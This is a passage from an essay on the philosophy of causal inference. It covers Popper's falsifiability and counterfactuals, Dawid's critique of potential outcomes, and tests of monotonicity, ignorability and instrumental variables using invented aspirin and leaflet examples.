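Popper thought metaphysical ideas could be meaningful and useful to science. He wrote that falsifiability draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it". He gave atomism as an example of a speculative idea that had helped science, and he doubted that anyone could make discoveries without faith in such ideas. He also called his criterion a convention, to be judged by how fruitful it is. So even if Y1 − Y0 is metaphysical, Popper's criterion alone does not imply that researchers should avoid it. Dawid reaches that conclusion by adding Jeffreys's law.

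### The moa that might have lived longer

Popper also used counterfactual conditionals. In an appendix to the English edition, he discussed the moa, a huge extinct bird from New Zealand. Suppose that a moa could live for sixty years or more in good conditions, but that a virus killed every one of them before the age of fifty. "All moas die before reaching the age of fifty" is then true of every moa that ever lived, but it is not a law of nature, because a moa that escaped the virus would have lived longer.

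Popper called a statement *naturally necessary* if it holds in every world that has our laws, whatever its initial conditions. Initial conditions include the presence of a virus and the distances between the planets. "If A, then necessarily B" is true when the ordinary conditional "if A, then B" is naturally necessary. Popper thought this was what some other authors meant by counterfactual conditionals. Nobody can prove that a statement is naturally necessary, but one can refute the claim by finding or creating conditions in which the statement fails.

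Hanzel (1999), in *Popper's Moa*, notes that Popper, in a 1968 addendum, gave up trying to define natural necessity. But the link between laws and counterfactuals does not depend on his definition. Lange (2004), in *A Note on Scientific Essentialism, Laws of Nature, and Counterfactual Conditionals*, treats the special capacity of laws to support counterfactuals as something a theory of laws has to explain.

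This part of Popper supports Pearl on resistors, because Ohm's law supports counterfactuals about currents that nobody applied. It supports him less on headaches. Suppose the laws of nature give a headache like Ben's a 22% chance of clearing up without aspirin, and determine nothing more about the outcome. Then it is not naturally necessary that anyone in exactly Ben's condition who goes without aspirin recovers, nor that such a person does not recover. On Popper's definition, both counterfactuals about Ben are false, and Ben has no definite Y0. This is close to Shafer's view that the question of what would have happened has an answer only if Nature could have predicted it.

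We also cannot give meaning to the pair by imagining an experiment that measures both outcomes. Popper pointed out that, on his definition, if the first half of a conditional is physically impossible, the conditional is true whatever its second half says. If nobody can look at the centre of the sun, it is true that anyone who looked there would see a flower-pot. Ben cannot both take and not take aspirin on the same occasion, so "if he did both, we would find that aspirin harmed him" is true, and so is "if he did both, we would find that aspirin helped him".

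Popper and Dawid disagree about what theories are for. Popper rejected *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are only tools for predicting observations. He argued that it doesn't solve the problem it is meant to solve, because even ordinary statements go beyond what we observe. "Here is a glass of water" implies much about how the glass and the water will behave, so observation can test it but never fully verify it. Dawid calls instrumentalism one of the "guiding spirits" of his programme. He considers Popper's belief in true theories irrelevant to falsification as a method, and recommends applying the method's own standard to the method itself by removing metaphysical concepts from it.

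Someone who accepts Popper's criterion but not instrumentalism can agree that "aspirin cured this headache" is untestable and still think it is either true or false. Dawid requires only that a model survive its tests. His objection to potential outcomes therefore depends on instrumentalism, which Popper did not accept.

### A fair coin that always lands heads

Causal claims about treatments are mostly about probabilities, and probabilistic claims are a problem for Popper's criterion. Take the model that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent. If the coin landed heads 1,000 times in a row, everyone would give up the model, but the result would not contradict it, because the model gives such a run a tiny but nonzero probability. For the same reason, no finite run of tosses can contradict the model.

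Popper acknowledged that this must look like "a fatal blow" to his ideas, since physicists use probabilities successfully all the time. He also saw that unlimited appeals to chance could explain anything. If particles moved at random for long enough, there would almost certainly be a period in which they all moved as the law of gravity requires. He concluded that scientists should adopt a rule never to explain reproducible regularities as accumulations of accidents. Under this rule, a physicist who can repeatedly produce a deviation from the predicted frequency treats the probability claim as false, even though logic does not require it.

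Dawid proposed a stricter test in 2004. Observation refutes a probabilistic theory if the theory gives probability 1 to an event named in advance and the event does not happen. For the fair coin, the event could be that the proportion of heads converges to one half as the tosses go on forever. The model provably gives this event probability 1, so a proportion that settled at 60%, or never settled, would refute it. Dawid calls such an event a *Borel criterion*, after the mathematician Émile Borel.

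The event has to be chosen in advance because the fair-coin model gives each infinite sequence of heads and tails probability 0. Whatever sequence came up, a critic could say afterwards that the model had given probability 1 to "not this sequence" and had failed.

Testing a single event may not reveal that a model is wrong. A coin that alternates between heads and tails forever gives exactly the right proportion of heads for a fair coin but is plainly not random. To detect this, Dawid adds tests on selected tosses, chosen by a rule that can use only earlier results. If we select every toss that follows a head, half of the selected tosses should be heads, but with this coin they are all tails.

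No test of this kind can refute the claim that one particular toss has a 50% chance of heads. Changing that figure to 40% and leaving the rest alone does not change which events have probability 1 under the model. Only a complete theory, covering infinitely many tosses, can fail such a test. A definitive test also typically needs infinitely many observations, which nobody can make. Dawid calls this a "potentially serious conceptual and practical difficulty" and sees no way to avoid it within his framework.

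The difficulty affects the aspirin trial too. Suppose that 10,000 people went without aspirin and 3,000 of them recovered. The claim that aspirin harms 40% of people implies that at least 40% would recover without it. If so, the chance of so few recoveries would be far below one in a trillion, but not zero. On Dawid's strict test, only an endless trial could refute the claim, so in practice we have to rely on a rule like Popper's and ignore the tiny chance.

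Dawid cannot hold this against counterfactuals, because it applies equally to "60% of people recover with aspirin", which he accepts as a physical claim. The test still helps his case, because even an endless trial, the best possible one, would not show whether aspirin harms 10% or 20% of people. Given the recovery rates with and without aspirin, both claims assign probability 1 to exactly the same results.

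### An assumption, a model and a framework

Whether potential outcomes are falsifiable depends on whether we test a single assumption, a whole model or the general framework.

On its own, the monotonicity assumption that aspirin harms nobody rules out no observation. Only a person who would recover without aspirin but not with it could contradict the assumption, and no basic statement can describe such a case. The same is true of the assumption that Y0 and Y1 are independent, and of the claim that Ben, who took aspirin, had a Y0 of 1.

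Consistency is harder to classify. A researcher can treat it as part of the definition of Y1, so that whatever happens to an aspirin taker is their Y1, and then nothing could refute it. Another may use it to claim that the outcome is the same however the person came to take the tablet, and an experiment could refute that. Popper thought that the logical form of a system of statements cannot show whether it is a set of definitions or an empirical theory. We have to see how people use it, especially when results seem to contradict it.

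Few scientific assumptions rule out much by themselves. To predict something, scientists combine a theory with assumptions about the conditions and the instruments. If the prediction fails, they can deduce only that at least one part of the combination is false. This is *Duhem's problem*, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Popper accepted that a failed prediction counts against the whole system, and that researchers often have to guess which part to change. Sometimes the mistake is in a part that nobody had doubted, such as the concept of simultaneity that Einstein revised.

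Model A, in which aspirin helps 30% of people and harms nobody, is falsifiable in this wider sense because, combined with other assumptions, it rules out certain results.

| Possible result | The combination it would refute |
|---|---|
| 45% of people recover with aspirin | The 60% recovery rate, consistency and ignorability |
| Fewer people recover with aspirin than without it | "Aspirin harms nobody", consistency and ignorability |
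| Of those who recovered with aspirin, 20% recover from the next headache without it (Model A predicts 50%) | Model A, consistency, ignorability and "each person's type is the same at every headache" |

A combination of claims can easily be falsifiable even if some of them are irrelevant to its predictions. If we add to Newton's theory of gravity the claim that angels watch the planets, the combined theory still makes predictions that could fail, but none of them depend on the angels. In discussing Duhem's problem, Popper argued that a failed prediction does not count against any part of the system that the prediction does not depend on. He also proposed that scientists accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the system more falsifiable. His example of a good one was Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state.

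By that rule, "aspirin harms nobody" is a poor addition to a model that already contains the two recovery rates if each person gets one treatment for one headache, because it rules out no results that the rates allow. It becomes a good addition if the researcher also assumes that people's types are stable and follows them to the next headache, because the two assumptions together rule out the 20% in the table. Whether an assumption about the pair makes a model more open to refutation therefore depends on the rest of the model.

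Researchers do not always use such opportunities. In *Causal criteria and counterfactuals; nothing more (or less) than scientific common sense*, Phillips and Goodman (2006) complain that few epidemiological studies are designed to reduce the ambiguity that Duhem's problem creates. Researchers seldom repeat a study with better instruments and almost never apply an earlier statistical model unchanged to new data. Because they build a new model each time, too many things vary at once to tell which assumption is at fault. This complaint applies to causal research whether or not it uses potential outcomes.

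The potential-outcomes framework is just the idea that each unit has one outcome for each treatment. Some population of the four response types could produce any two recovery rates observed in a trial, since we can always give Y0 and Y1 those rates and treat them as independent. The framework is therefore compatible with every result of a simple trial, even if we add consistency and ignorability. A surprising result may lead a researcher to give up Model A but not potential outcomes.

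Phillips and Goodman would not count this as a fault, because they regard the counterfactual account as a definition of "cause", not a model. Engineers can learn something new about a real aeroplane by testing a small-scale model in a wind tunnel. They can't test a definition such as "heavier-than-air, fixed-wing, self-propelled flying vehicles" that way, but they need one to know what they are talking about. Phillips and Goodman could think of no other meaning that "cause" had in epidemiology, outside purely philosophical discussion. Shafer had already offered epidemiologists one based on prediction, so adopting the counterfactual definition is at least a choice.

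In later work, Popper used the term *metaphysical research programme* for a framework that is not itself testable but guides people towards theories that are. He once described Darwinism this way, though he afterwards withdrew part of what he had said. The term also fits the potential-outcome framework. We can judge such a programme by the testable models it produces and compare it with its rivals, but we cannot expect the programme itself to be falsifiable.

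### Would the same argument get rid of electrons?

Dawid objects that the pairing of Y0 and Y1 is unnecessary if it makes no difference to a conclusion, and untestable if it does. This resembles an older puzzle about *theoretical terms*, words such as "electron" that refer to things nobody observes directly. The philosopher Carl Hempel set it out in "The Theoretician's Dilemma" (1958). Scientists use theoretical terms to connect observations, such as the setting of a dial and a spot on a screen. If a term does not help to connect observations, it serves no purpose. If it does, a law could state the connection directly, so science does not need the term in either case.

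The logician William Craig showed in 1953 that theoretical terms can be eliminated in a precise sense. For any theory whose axioms a computer could recognise, and any division of its vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms, there is another such theory that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences.

To prove this, we number all the possible proofs in the original theory. Whenever proof number n ends in a purely observational statement S, we make "S and S and … and S", with S repeated n times, an axiom of the new theory. A computer can recognise these axioms by counting the repetitions and checking the proof with that number. The new theory implies every observational consequence of the original theory and nothing else about observations.

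Popper objected that Craig's method for eliminating theoretical terms turns infinitely many theorems into axioms, and that we still need the original theory to guide us. He also argued that the resulting system explains nothing and is not testable in the way an explanatory theory is. Hempel rejected the conclusion of his own dilemma, that theoretical terms are unnecessary, because he thought theories did more than let scientists deduce one observation from another.

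If a term were flawed whenever we could in principle do without it, Dawid's argument would count against electrons and the probabilities he uses himself, as well as potential outcomes.

Dawid's best reply is that he objects to models that lead to different conclusions but predict the same observations, and theories about electrons generally don't have this problem. If two physicists agree on the charge of the electron but disagree about its mass, their theories predict different paths for a beam of electrons in a magnetic field, so an experiment can decide between them. Statisticians who disagree about Models A and B report different shares of recoveries caused by aspirin, yet they predict the same results for every trial of the same kind.

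Physicists have reacted to the same problem much as Dawid does. Newton believed in absolute space, in which every object has a true speed. But according to his own mechanics, every experiment would turn out the same whatever constant speed the solar system had through absolute space. Later physicists gave up absolute speed but kept mass, although both were theoretical quantities in Newton's physics.

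A defender of counterfactuals can accept this standard and still keep some claims about pairs of potential outcomes. Learning how Y0 and Y1 go together requires assumptions about how people respond over time, just as measuring an electron's mass requires assumptions about the field and the apparatus. If a person's responses are stable, the pairing affects what happens at their next headache, so claims about it can be tested under those assumptions. If their responses change at random from one headache to the next, the pairing is more like absolute speed, which makes no difference to anything we could observe.

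## Which assumptions data can refute

Without assuming that people's responses are stable, researchers can also learn something about the joint distribution of Y0 and Y1 by comparing the results of a trial with the results when people choose their own treatment. Pearl had told Dawid that this comparison could refute ignorability and monotonicity. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, worked out which results would refute them.

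### A trial and a survey

In the aspirin trial, 60% of people recovered with aspirin and 30% without it. Suppose researchers also survey people from the same population who decide for themselves whether to take aspirin. Half take it, and 90% of them recover. The other half decline it, and 50% of them recover. Overall, 70% of those surveyed recover.

Ignorability, the assumption that people's choices are unrelated to their potential outcomes, is false in the survey. If it held, those who chose aspirin would have recovered at the trial's rate of 60%, and they did not. Comparing the survey's two groups gives an effect of 40 points instead of the true 30. Although many researchers would discard the survey for this reason, it is informative when combined with the trial because the people who chose aspirin differ from those who declined it.

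Monotonicity, the assumption that aspirin harms nobody, is also false. If it were true, the 70% of people who recovered in the survey would also have recovered had everybody taken aspirin, because the choosers took it anyway and it would not have stopped any decliner from recovering. But the trial shows that only 60% of people would recover if everybody took aspirin.

We can also work out whom aspirin harms. Of every 100 people in the survey, 50 choose aspirin, and 45 of those 50 recover. According to the trial, 60 of the 100 would recover if they all took aspirin. The choosers account for 45 of those 60, so only 15 of the 50 decliners would recover with aspirin, compared with the 25 who recover without it. The trial also implies that 30 of the 100 would recover if nobody took aspirin. The decliners account for 25 of those 30, so only 5 of the 50 choosers would recover without it.

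| Group | Recover with aspirin | Recover without aspirin | Share that aspirin would harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers (half) | 90% (survey) | 10% (calculated) | 0% to 10% |
| Decliners (half) | 30% (calculated) | 50% (survey) | 20% to 50% |
| **Everyone** | 60% (trial) | 30% (trial) | 10% to 30% |

Even if the 15 decliners who would recover with aspirin are all among the 25 who recover without it, the other 10 of those 25 recover only without it. Aspirin would therefore harm at least 10% of the population. This refutes Model A, in which aspirin harms nobody. The data are still consistent with Model B, in which aspirin harms 30%, and with the model in which Y0 and Y1 are independent and aspirin harms 12%.

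### The general test

If a treatment harms nobody, the recovery rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rate when nobody is treated and the rate when everybody is. In the example, that means between 30% and 60%. The rate under free choice can exceed the rate when everybody is treated only if some people are better off without the treatment.

*Monotonicity* (Mueller and Pearl 2023) gives an invented example that fails the test at the other end. In a trial of an antidepressant, 58% of patients recover with the drug and 47% without it. When patients choose, 60% take the drug. Of these, 30% recover, compared with 50% of those who decline it, so 38% recover overall. The drug company says that patients with worse depression choose the drug. That could explain why the choosers recover less often than the decliners, but not why they recover less often than they would have without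 the drug. By the same subtraction as before, 45% of the choosers would have recovered without it, so the drug harms at least 15% of them, or 9% of all patients.

The test checks whether the treatment lowers the recovery rate among decliners or among choosers. The treatment lowers the rate among decliners exactly when the survey's recovery rate is higher than the rate with everyone treated. It lowers the rate among choosers exactly when the survey's rate is lower than the rate with nobody treated. Monotonicity implies that a treatment cannot lower the recovery rate of any group we could pick out beforehand, and we can test this part of the assumption with the data.

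Passing the test does not show that monotonicity is true. Tian and Pearl proved that any results that pass could have come from a population in which the treatment harms nobody, but the same results could usually also have come from one in which it harms many people. If 60% of the choosers and 30% of the decliners had recovered, the same rates as in the trial, the survey would have added no information, and Models A and B would both have fitted the data.

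Data can prove monotonicity only in exceptional cases. In another of Mueller and Pearl's examples, 55% of patients choose a drug, and 40% of them recover, while 60% of those who decline it recover. In the trial, 67% recover with the drug and 27% without it. Subtracting the observed recoveries from the trial's rates shows that no chooser would recover without the drug and every decliner would recover with it, so the drug cannot harm anyone. If the trial's figures had been slightly different, some harm would have been possible.

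The comparison cannot test all of ignorability. Suppose that the choosers are a Model A population and the decliners are a Model B population. Both groups would recover at 60% with aspirin and 30% without it, so the survey would show the same recovery rates as a randomized trial. People's choices would still be related to the pair of outcomes, because aspirin would harm 30% of the decliners and none of the choosers. Tian and Pearl distinguish ignorability for each potential outcome separately, which researchers can test with a trial and a survey, from ignorability for the two together, which they call untestable.

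### What the refutation assumes

The calculation assumes consistency, which here means that the 45 choosers who recovered would also have recovered if the trial had assigned them aspirin. This assumption fails if, for example, a tablet works better for people who chose it and believe in it.

Consistency has a testable consequence of its own. In the survey, 45% of people took aspirin and recovered, so at least 45% of the trial's aspirin group should recover. Another 5% took it and did not recover, so at most 95% of that group should recover. For the group without aspirin, the limits are 25% and 75%. If only 40% of the trial's aspirin group had recovered, no mixture of the four response types could have produced both the survey and trial results, whether or not aspirin harmed anyone.

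That result would count against consistency only if the trial and the survey represented the same population. Tian and Pearl acknowledged that a failure of the monotonicity test might also mean that the two groups were not comparable. They suggested that researchers who are sure on theoretical grounds that a treatment harms nobody could use the test to check comparability instead. They defended comparing the trial with the survey by arguing that if both samples come from one population, the effects measured in the trial must hold in the survey too. Without that principle, they wrote, experiments would tell us nothing about the population at large.

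In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn called it highly implausible to assume that the two samples match. They cited the TARGET study of osteoarthritis drugs, in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two groups of centres had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the start, and outcomes differed between the groups even for patients on lumiracoxib.

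Dawid and Senn also pointed out that trials are designed to compare like with like, and that researchers often carry over only the comparison. Drug companies, for instance, test a new formulation on healthy young volunteers and apply the ratio of drug levels between the two formulations to frail elderly patients, without expecting the absolute levels to be the same. The monotonicity test needs the absolute recovery rates to carry over too, because it compares the trial's 60% with the survey's 70%. Suppose only the 30-point effect carries over, and 75% of the surveyed population would recover with aspirin and 45% without it. The survey's 70% lies between these rates, so aspirin might harm nobody.

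Mueller and Pearl (2022) conceded in a footnote to *Personalized Decision Making* that clinical experts rarely assume people respond alike inside and outside a trial, because taking part creates fears and expectations. One remedy would be to ask all participants, before random assignment, whether they would choose aspirin. Among those who said no, researchers could then compare people who got aspirin with people who did not, without using a second sample, though people might not always do what they said they would.

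The conclusion that aspirin harms at least 10% of people also depends on a third assumption, that each person's responses are settled in advance. Recovery might instead depend on chance events after the person decides, with each decliner having a 50% chance of recovering without aspirin and a 30% chance with it. The survey and trial results would be the same, and aspirin would still be bad for decliners, but there would be no particular 10% of people who would have recovered only without it.

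### Stating the result without counterfactuals

Dawid and Senn derived the 30% figure for decliners without potential outcomes. They used a variable for the treatment that a person would like to have, which exists before anyone applies a treatment, much like age or severity. They assumed that people who want aspirin and get it have the same distribution of outcomes whether they took it freely or an experimenter assigned it. The calculation is then:

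(60% − 45%) ÷ 50% = 30%

The 60% is the trial's recovery rate with aspirin. The other two figures are from the survey, where 45% of people chose aspirin and recovered, and 50% declined it. Nobody in this argument has both a Y0 and a Y1. The conclusion that 30% of decliners would recover if they all took aspirin is a single-world claim about a group. Researchers could test it by giving aspirin to people who say they would decline it but agree to take part.

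"Aspirin harms at least 10% of individuals" is a cross-world claim, so it cannot be restated as a claim about a group's outcomes. The data refute monotonicity by showing that one of its implications about a group is false. A critic such as Dawid can accept that finding, which matters for treating headaches, without accepting any count of harmed individuals.

Mueller and Pearl's simplest example shows how much data of this kind can still settle between rival counterfactual models. In a trial, 10% of patients die whether or not they get a drug. One model says that the drug affects nobody, and another says that it saves 10% and kills 10%. If everyone survives when patients choose for themselves, the first model is false, because a drug that affects nobody could not make their choice matter. If instead everyone who takes the drug dies and everyone who avoids it survives, the second model is false.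 The drug could not have saved the takers, who died, and the avoiders did not need saving. (Given the trial's results, this can happen only if exactly 10% take the drug.)

### When the shares add up to 130%

In many studies researchers can randomise only something that influences who takes the treatment. Such a variable is an *instrument* if it is unrelated to the other factors that affect the outcome and affects the outcome only by changing who takes the treatment. The second condition is called *exclusion*. In the trial where some people left their tablets in the packet, the coin toss was an instrument as long as receiving a packet did not itself affect anyone's headache.

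Economists had long thought the conditions for a valid instrumental variable were untestable, because they concern unmeasured factors. Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, showed that they have a testable consequence.

Suppose that researchers give everyone with a headache an aspirin and toss a coin to decide which of two leaflets to put with it. The cheerful leaflet promises quick relief, and the gloomy one lists side effects. Among people with the cheerful leaflet, 60% take the aspirin and recover. Among people with the gloomy leaflet, 70% take it and do not recover. If the leaflet is an instrument, this is impossible:

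1. By consistency, the 60% who took aspirin and recovered have Y1 = 1. So at least 60% of the cheerful group have Y1 = 1.
2. By the same reasoning, at least 70% of the gloomy group have Y1 = 0.
3. By exclusion, a person's Y1 does not depend on the leaflet. Since a coin decided who got which leaflet, the share of people with Y1 = 1 is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error.
4. So at least 60% of people have Y1 = 1 and at least 70% have Y1 = 0. But nobody has both, and 60% + 70% = 130%.

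By Pearl's *instrumental inequality*, two such shares cannot add up to more than 100%. The same limit holds with the leaflets swapped, and for people who do not take the aspirin, which makes four inequalities.

Pearl's proof does not use Y0, so it does not test how Y0 and Y1 are related. It does not require fixed responses either, because it allows each person a probability of recovery with aspirin. It jointly tests consistency, exclusion and the random assignment of the leaflets. If the data fail the test and researchers are sure that the coin toss was fair, Pearl concludes that the assignment must have affected people directly, perhaps because the gloomy leaflet made their headaches worse. If they can rule out direct effects, for example with a placebo, the groups must have differed from the start.

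Wang, Robins and Richardson (2016), in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, showed how to check the inequality with ordinary statistical tests. In the example, people in the cheerful group score 1 if they take aspirin and recover, and 0 otherwise. People in the gloomy group score 0 if they take aspirin and do not recover, and 1 otherwise. If the leaflet is an instrument, the average score cannot be higher in the cheerful group than in the gloomy group. The averages are 60% and 30%, and researchers can use any standard test for comparing two percentages to check whether chance explains the gap.

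### Bad instruments that pass

Suppose instead that half of each group take the aspirin, everyone with the cheerful leaflet recovers, and nobody with the gloomy leaflet does. The instrument passes even though the obvious explanation is that the leaflets affect headaches, because the shares add up to exactly 100%, both for people who take aspirin and for people who don't. The cheerful leaflet might have persuaded exactly those who would recover with aspirin to take it, while the gloomy leaflet persuaded exactly the others.

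This escape is possible only because different people might take aspirin in the two groups. In the earlier example, at least 60% took it with one leaflet and at least 70% with the other, so some people must have been willing to take it with either, and the leaflet could not have changed their treatment. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) notes that the inequality detects only "gross" violations, but recommends that researchers always check it when their data are categorical.

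If the treatment is a dose that can take any value, no such test exists. Each person's dose might differ slightly depending on the leaflet, so we can always attribute a difference in outcomes to the difference in dose. Pearl conjectured in 1995 that the assumptions about an instrument for such a treatment could fit any data, and Bonet (2001) proved it.

Bonet also found that Pearl's inequality misses some detectable failures when the instrument has more than two values. This can happen with a hypothetical third leaflet if half of the people who receive it take the aspirin and do not recover, while the other half do not take it and recover.

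| Leaflet | Half who take aspirin | Half who do not | Response type that nobody can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Recover | Recover | Recovers neither way |
| Gloomy | Do not recover | Do not recover | Recovers either way |
| Third | Do not recover | Recover | Helped by aspirin |

The data still satisfy all of Pearl's inequalities. But if the leaflets were assigned at random, each group should contain the same mixture of response types. The three groups together then rule out every type except people whom aspirin harms. Yet half of the cheerful group took aspirin and recovered, so aspirin cannot harm everyone. The data therefore refute the assumption that the leaflets are unrelated to the *pair* of potential outcomes, although they are consistent with the leaflets being unrelated to each outcome separately.

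We can state what fails here without referring to pairs of potential outcomes, although it looks like a cross-world assumption that data can refute without assuming stable responses. Randomisation should make the groups alike in every background factor, and once those factors and the tablet are fixed, the leaflet should make no difference to recovery. Under these assumptions, no mixture of background factors fits all three rows. The result does not let us tell Model A from Model B.

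### Later tests

Some later work sharpened these tests by also assuming that there are no contrarians, people who would take the treatment if discouraged but not if encouraged. Economists call this assumption monotonicity too, but it concerns who takes the treatment, not whom the treatment harms. If there are no contrarians, everyone who takes aspirin with the gloomy leaflet would also take it with the cheerful one, so the share who take it and recover cannot be smaller with the cheerful leaflet. Shares of 20% with the cheerful leaflet and 30% with the gloomy one would therefore refute the combined assumptions, although they would satisfy Pearl's inequality.

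*A Test for Instrument Validity* (Kitagawa 2015) extended this idea to outcomes with many values, such as earnings. For every band of earnings, the share of people who take the treatment and end up in that band must be at least as large among those the instrument encourages as among those it does not. The difference is the share of people who take the treatment only if encouraged and whose earnings with treatment fall in that band. This share cannot be negative. Kitagawa proved that this is the strongest testable consequence of the assumptions.

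In 2020, Kédagni and Mourifié published inequalities that do not require the assumption about contrarians. *Pairwise Valid Instruments* (2022) explains that these inequalities test exclusion together with the assumption that the instrument is unrelated to the potential outcomes jointly, as in the example with three leaflets. According to *Sharp Testable Implications of Encouragement Designs* (2024), they capture everything testable about these two assumptions when the treatment and the outcome each have two values.

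When an instrument fails one of Kitagawa's inequalities, the researcher does not know whether exclusion is violated or some people are defiers, who do the opposite of what the instrument encourages. Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, developed tests that can distinguish violations of exclusion from violations of assumptions about who takes the treatment. These tests ease Duhem's problem of identifying which assumption failed, but only for these two kinds of assumption.

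### Living near a college

Wang, Robins and Richardson applied their test to a well-known instrument, living near a four-year college, which some economists had used to study whether education raises earnings. These economists worried that ambitious people both study longer and earn more. They reasoned that living near a college makes further study easier but does not otherwise affect earnings. This reasoning has obvious weaknesses, since areas with colleges may have better schools and more motivated families.

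The data covered 3,010 men from the US National Longitudinal Survey of Young Men. The treatment was education beyond high school, and the outcome was whether a man's wage was above the median. The researchers checked the inequalities within subgroups of similar men, using three definitions of "similar".

| Men alike in | Subgroups | Smallest p-value among the four inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 24 | 0.010 |
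| Work experience and race | 47 | 0.132 |
| Work experience, race and region | 819 | 1.000 |

A p-value is the probability, if the assumptions are true, of results at least this far from what they allow. The first row is therefore evidence against the instrument. Among men with the same work experience, either living near a college affected earnings directly in some subgroups, or it was related to something unrecorded, such as motivation, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

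The instrument passes easily in the third row, but this is weak support. The 3,010 men are split into 819 subgroups, fewer than four men per subgroup on average, so the test had little chance of detecting a violation. Wang, Robins and Richardson pointed out that, even with a very large sample, passing would show only that the model is compatible with the data. They also warned against calling the instrument valid in just the subgroups that pass, unless there is an independent reason to think it works for those men and not for the others.

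Some tests used in instrumental variable studies check only the statistical formula. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) re-examines data on 9,275 Americans to see whether joining a 401(k), an employer's retirement plan, makes people more likely to open an individual retirement account. The instrument is whether the employer makes the worker eligible for the plan. The original analysis assumed that the probability of being eligible followed a simple formula based on income, age and family circumstances, and a standard test firmly rejected that formula. A more flexible formula passed the test, and the estimated effect then fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percentage points and was no longer clearly different from zero. Neither test result bears on exclusion, because if employers with good retirement plans also encourage their staff to save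 in other ways, the instrument is invalid however well the formula fits.

Researchers can look for such problems with *negative controls*, which are variables that should be unrelated to a valid instrument, such as the income of a man's grandparents in the college study. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2025) show in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* that the usual checks on instruments are tests of this kind. The instrument would be suspect if men near colleges had richer grandparents. Even if they did not, the families might still differ in motivation, which nobody recorded.

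## Claims about two incompatible worlds

In the aspirin example, a trial and a survey together show that aspirin harms at least 10% of people, but not whether it harms 10% or 30%. Researchers in Pearl's tradition have since proved that gaps like this are typical. They have also found that experiments can test some claims that had seemed to require observing two incompatible worlds.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

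Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Seeing* covers which things occur together, such as how many of the people who choose aspirin recover. A survey can answer that. *Doing* covers what would happen if someone acted, such as how many people would recover if everyone took aspirin. Answering that takes a trial, or assumptions that stand in for one. *Imagining* covers what would have happened if things had gone differently. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) give the example "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" They formally define a third-level question as one that involves the joint probability of events in more than one world, such as Y0 = 0 and Y1 = 1 for the same person.

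Under the *causal hierarchy theorem*, complete data from one level almost never answer every question at the next. In one example, half of the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it, so the treatment may affect nobody, or it may save half and kill the other half. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without it in the second. Dawid used such pairs of models to argue against counterfactuals, whereas this pair illustrates a theorem about Pearl's own models. Pearl wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that experiments alone cannot answer retrospective questions. His trial of repeated headaches avoids this problem only if people respond in the same way each time.

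"Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from all possible models of the same variables has zero probability of being one whose trial data settle every third-level question, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line with no width. This holds for any smooth distribution, meaning one that does not pile probability onto particular models. Such models do exist. For example, if nobody recovers without aspirin, aspirin cannot harm anyone, and the recovery rate with aspirin is the share of people it helps. Survey data never settle every question about trial results, because for every model there is another that fits the same survey and predicts different trial results.

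The theorem is weaker than it may sound. Real systems are not models drawn at random, and a light switch that always works is one of the theorem's exceptions. The theorem also counts a question as unsettled however narrow the range of possible answers. If 0.1% of people recover without aspirin, the harmed share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1%, and the difference would matter to few doctors. The theorem is about the whole set of third-level questions, so it may still be possible to answer some of them from data.

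But it does undermine one way of defending an assumption. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes researchers who justify an assumption by pointing out that it rules out only a negligible set of models. Nobody can defend monotonicity this way, because it requires the harmed share to be exactly zero, which rules out nearly all models.

The theorem does not address Dawid's deeper doubt, because it assumes that a structural model lies behind the data. Bareinboim and colleagues mention his scepticism about the third level and reply that the level exists once we accept such a model, but Dawid does not accept one.

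### An effect that needs two worlds

Researchers who ask how a treatment works can reach the third level without noticing. Suppose the trial used a night-time tablet that makes some people sleepy, and that a nap can itself clear a headache. The nap is then a *mediator* (M), a variable through which the treatment acts. Researchers may want to know how much of the tablet's 30-point effect comes from the extra naps. To find out, they run a second trial in which they toss one coin to decide whether each person gets the tablet and another to decide whether that person must nap or stay awake.

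| | Share who nap if left alone | Recover if kept awake | Recover if made to nap | Recover if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tablet** | 25% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| **Tablet** | 50% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The tablet adds 20 points among people whom the researchers keep awake, and 20 points among people whom they make nap. Robins, Rotnitzky and Vansteelandt, in *Discussion of "Principal stratification designs"*, call this the *controlled* direct effect. A trial can measure it, but it describes a situation in which nobody naps or everybody does. To divide the original 30 points into a part that passes through naps and a part that does not, researchers use the *natural direct effect*:

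natural direct effect = mean of Y(1, M0) − mean of Y0

M0 is whether a person would nap without the tablet. Y(1, M0) is how the person would do if they took the tablet but napped or not, as they would have without it. This refers to two worlds at once, one in which the person takes the tablet and one in which they don't, which determines whether they nap.

Pearl's *mediation formula* calculates the first term by combining the recovery rates with the tablet and the nap rates without it:

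75% × 40% + 25% × 80% = 50%

The natural direct effect is then 50 − 30 = 20 points, which leaves 10 points for the naps.

The calculation assumes that M0 is independent of Y(1, m), the outcome with the tablet when the researchers set the nap to m. This means that if everyone took the tablet and had the same nap setting, people who would nap without the tablet would have the same distribution of outcomes as other people. Researchers can observe M0 only in people who do not take the tablet and Y(1, m) only in people who do, so no assignment of tablets and naps would show both for the same person.

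We can work out what the trials imply without this assumption. Of every 100 people, 25 would nap without the tablet and 75 would not. With the tablet, 40 of the 100 would recover if kept awake and 80 would recover if made to nap.

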